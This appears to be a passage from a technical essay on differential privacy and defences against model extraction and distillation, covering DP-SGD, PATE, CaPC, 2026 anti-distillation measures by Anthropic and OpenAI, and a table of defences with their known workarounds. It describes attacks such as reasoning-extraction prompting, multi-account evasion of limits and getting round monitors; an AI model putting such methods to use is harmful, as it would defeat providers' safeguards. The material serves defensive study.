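Differential privacy limits how much the presence or absence of one record can affect what a computation releases. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised procedure *A* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means the output would have been almost as likely without the record. The term *δ* allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails.

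This limits membership inference by any attacker. At *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, the output can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most exp(1), or 2.72. An attacker who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends with odds of at most 2.72 to 1, or 73%. One who starts at 1% reaches at most 2.7%. The attack's true-positive rate can also be at most 2.72 times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it could identify at most 0.27% of the training records, compared with the 8.4% that the likelihood-ratio attack identified on undefended classifiers.

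The ceiling rises quickly with *ε*. At *ε* = 8, the attacker who starts at 50% could in principle reach 99.97%. Protection is also weaker for people with several records. If *ε* = 1 applies to each photograph, a person with seven photographs in the training data is guaranteed only *ε* = 7.

**Training with differential privacy.** Developers usually apply the definition during training, with a method called DP-SGD:

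1. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates the change in the parameters that would best fit that example.
2. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, changes of size 0.4, 0.8 and 5 become 0.4, 0.8 and 1.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters.

Differentially private training limits how much an unusual record can change the model and adds noise to hide the influence that remains. The guarantee covers the finished parameters, so it holds for any number of queries, encrypted or not, and even if the developer publishes the model.

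The noise reduces accuracy. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with *ε* of at most 2 and released in September 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so it may not protect a text that appears in thousands of passages, such as a famous novel.

In medicine, lost accuracy can cause physical harm. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials of warfarin dosing. When they set *ε* low enough to prevent the inversion attack, the less accurate doses raised the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

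Differential privacy was not designed to stop model inversion, because most of what inversion recovers is typical of a class. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, DP-SGD reduced the success rate of face inversion to about 21% only when the classifier's accuracy fell to 61.7%. Their smoothing method reduced inversion to the same success rate with the classifier's accuracy at 98.4%.

**Predictions with differential privacy.** A provider can instead train the model normally and add the noise to its answers. In PATE, a method from 2016, the developer trains, say, 250 models on separate shares of the records and combines their predictions by vote, so one patient's record can change only one vote. If 180 models predict "pneumonia" and 70 predict "healthy", adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each count almost never changes the winner. With a vote of 135 to 115, it changes the winner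 about 24% of the time, so the noise mostly affects close votes.

Every answer released this way weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers at *ε* = 0.1 add up to *ε* = 10. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but the provider still has to stop answering at some point.

Choquette-Choo, Natalie Dullerud, Adam Dziedzic and others showed in 2021 that the noise can be added inside a secure computation. In their system, CaPC, a hospital encrypts a patient's data and sends it to several other hospitals, each with its own model. Each model's vote exists only as secret shares. A helper called the privacy guardian adds noise to the combined votes without seeing them, and a garbled circuit reveals only the winning label to the hospital that asked. Nobody else sees the query, and the label meets the definition of differential privacy for the other hospitals' patients.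 The design depends on the guardian not pooling its shares with the hospitals.

**Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction.** It protects what is specific to one record, whereas a thief wants what the model learned from all of them. Two models trained on datasets that differ by one patient will diagnose almost everyone alike, so either is worth stealing. The privacy guarantee holds even if the developer publishes every weight, so it does not keep the weights secret. If the company with the two-feature logistic regression had trained it with DP-SGD, the same three queries would still recover its weights, including the training noise, and the copy would protect the patients as well as the original does.

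### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

After the copying campaigns of 2026, both companies tightened their defences, mainly to protect their models' hidden reasoning. The only large-scale measurements of such defences on commercial services come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic wrote in October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, defines this as a fall in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure does not measure the share of attacks blocked or how well the resulting copies work. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign it never noticed would not affect the figure.

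A 90% cut to the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert thinks Moonshot and MiniMax collected would leave 15 to 40 billion, a range that includes the 20 billion used for Olmo 3. A 99% cut would leave only 1.5 to 4 billion, well below the Olmo 3 figure.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes Anthropic's main tool as a two-stage classifier. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 errors a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), customers can be charged for a blocked request that gets no answer. Anthropic also had to ask some developers to change how their software uses Claude.

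On 20 November, OpenAI published success rates from its own tests, in which six AI models played the attacker, saw only what an outside user sees and changed tactics in response to the answers. Attacks that tried to extract the model's reasoning about an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

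The model and the safeguards both changed between the two tests, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. They also do not measure how much real attackers obtained. As a rough guide, of the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI recorded on two days in July, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one.

OpenAI trained the model on attacks that had worked before, so that it would refuse requests for its reasoning. It also added classifiers that check the prompts, the answers, and the values that the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could be hidden. To stop the trick that the July operators used, the service now ties each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a client edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read a newer model's reasoning.

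Some of the burden falls on honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, which discards the new models' reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers its own method of shortening conversations that avoids this problem. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate.

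The Japanese report also gives scores for OpenAI's student models. After light reinforcement learning, students trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and students trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. These figures are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the students trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore slows a copier moderately under some conditions.

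Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if its outputs still let an attacker reconstruct the approximate reasoning. They suggest that defences that act on whole batches of queries might do better. Both companies already look for groups of accounts that act together. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

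If OpenAI or Anthropic ran their models under encryption, they could not use the classifiers that read prompts and answers unless they ran those inside the protocol too. Trained refusals would remain because they are part of the model. The protocol could also withhold the model's reasoning by revealing only the final answer.

Some evidence about accounts would also remain visible if queries were encrypted. Anthropic noticed in February that accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, both of which a provider can see without reading the requests' contents. But encryption would hide the sign Anthropic describes as most telling, which was tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

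### Limits on accounts and signed inputs

Query limits still work when queries are encrypted. They matter because a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can obtain, as *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the main American developers.

Attackers get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned. The campaign it attributed to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than many ordinary users have. A limit low enough to stop it would have inconvenienced paying customers. Stricter checks on who opens an account would make each one more expensive. Anthropic has tightened these checks for the education, research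 and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most.

Private services can, by design, make it harder to detect accounts that work together. Apple's private cloud authorises requests with single-use credentials that do not identify the user. Such a service could still give each account a fixed number of credentials, but it could not later identify which accounts had worked together.

Allen and colleagues argue that rules built into models will prove inadequate as AI systems gain autonomy, and that secure cryptographic pipelines can provide guarantees that such rules cannot. One of their tools is the oracle, a component that proves where a piece of data came from. Applied to model theft, the argument would be that a provider can refuse any input without a valid signature, for example from a hospital scanner, and answer each signed input only once. The protocol can check the signature without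 revealing the scan, so the defence works on encrypted queries.

Requiring signed inputs would stop several of the attacks in earlier sections. An attacker could not invent images, change an input slightly to measure a slope, or refine a synthetic face. The warfarin attack would also fail, because it needs predictions for 18 versions of the same patient's record and only one would be signed.

It would not stop an attacker who has genuine data. A hospital's own patient records are enough to extract a logistic regression, and Jagielski and colleagues copied the house-number classifier using answers to only 250 real photographs. It would not stop membership inference either, because the attacker already has the person's real record and needs to submit it only once. Allen and colleagues note that an oracle can show that data came from a certain source but not that the data is true. For example,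 a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing any image the attacker chooses.

Signatures also exclude many legitimate uses. Nobody can sign a question typed into a chatbot as genuine, and a doctor may have good reason to ask how a prediction would change if the patient were ten years older. Signed inputs therefore suit narrow services with trusted equipment, such as medical imaging, and would do little to help the companies that complained about distillation in 2026.

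The table lists how each defence fares when the provider cannot read the queries or the answers.

| Defence | Known way round it | Under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Search for the point where the rounded score changes, or train a copy | Works if the protocol rounds before revealing the answer |
| Labels only | Label-only attacks, with more queries | Works, and the protocol picks the label |
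| Random noise on scores, as in RobPI | Repeat queries and average, or train a copy | Works, since the provider can add noise to ciphertexts |
| Scores altered to mislead a copy | Train on labels alone | Works only if the protocol calculates the changes, at extra cost |
| Smoothed labels | Train a copy | Should work, but multiplies the cost of each query |
| Monitoring, as in PRADA and SEAT | Natural inputs, several accounts, covert learning | Fails, except in trusted hardware or at great cost |
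| Classifiers that detect requests for reasoning | New wording, though few attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests | Fail unless they run inside the protocol |
| Watermark trained into the model | Removal by further training | Works, but only proves theft afterwards |
| Watermark in selected answers, as in DAWN | Removal by further training | Fails as designed, since the provider cannot record the queries |
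| Training with differential privacy | None for single records, within the limit set by *ε*, but does not prevent copying | Works |
| Predictions with differential privacy, as in CaPC | None within the privacy budget, but does not prevent copying | Works, with the noise added inside the protocol |
| Account limits | Many accounts | Works |
| Signed inputs | Genuine or staged inputs | Works if the protocol checks the signatures |
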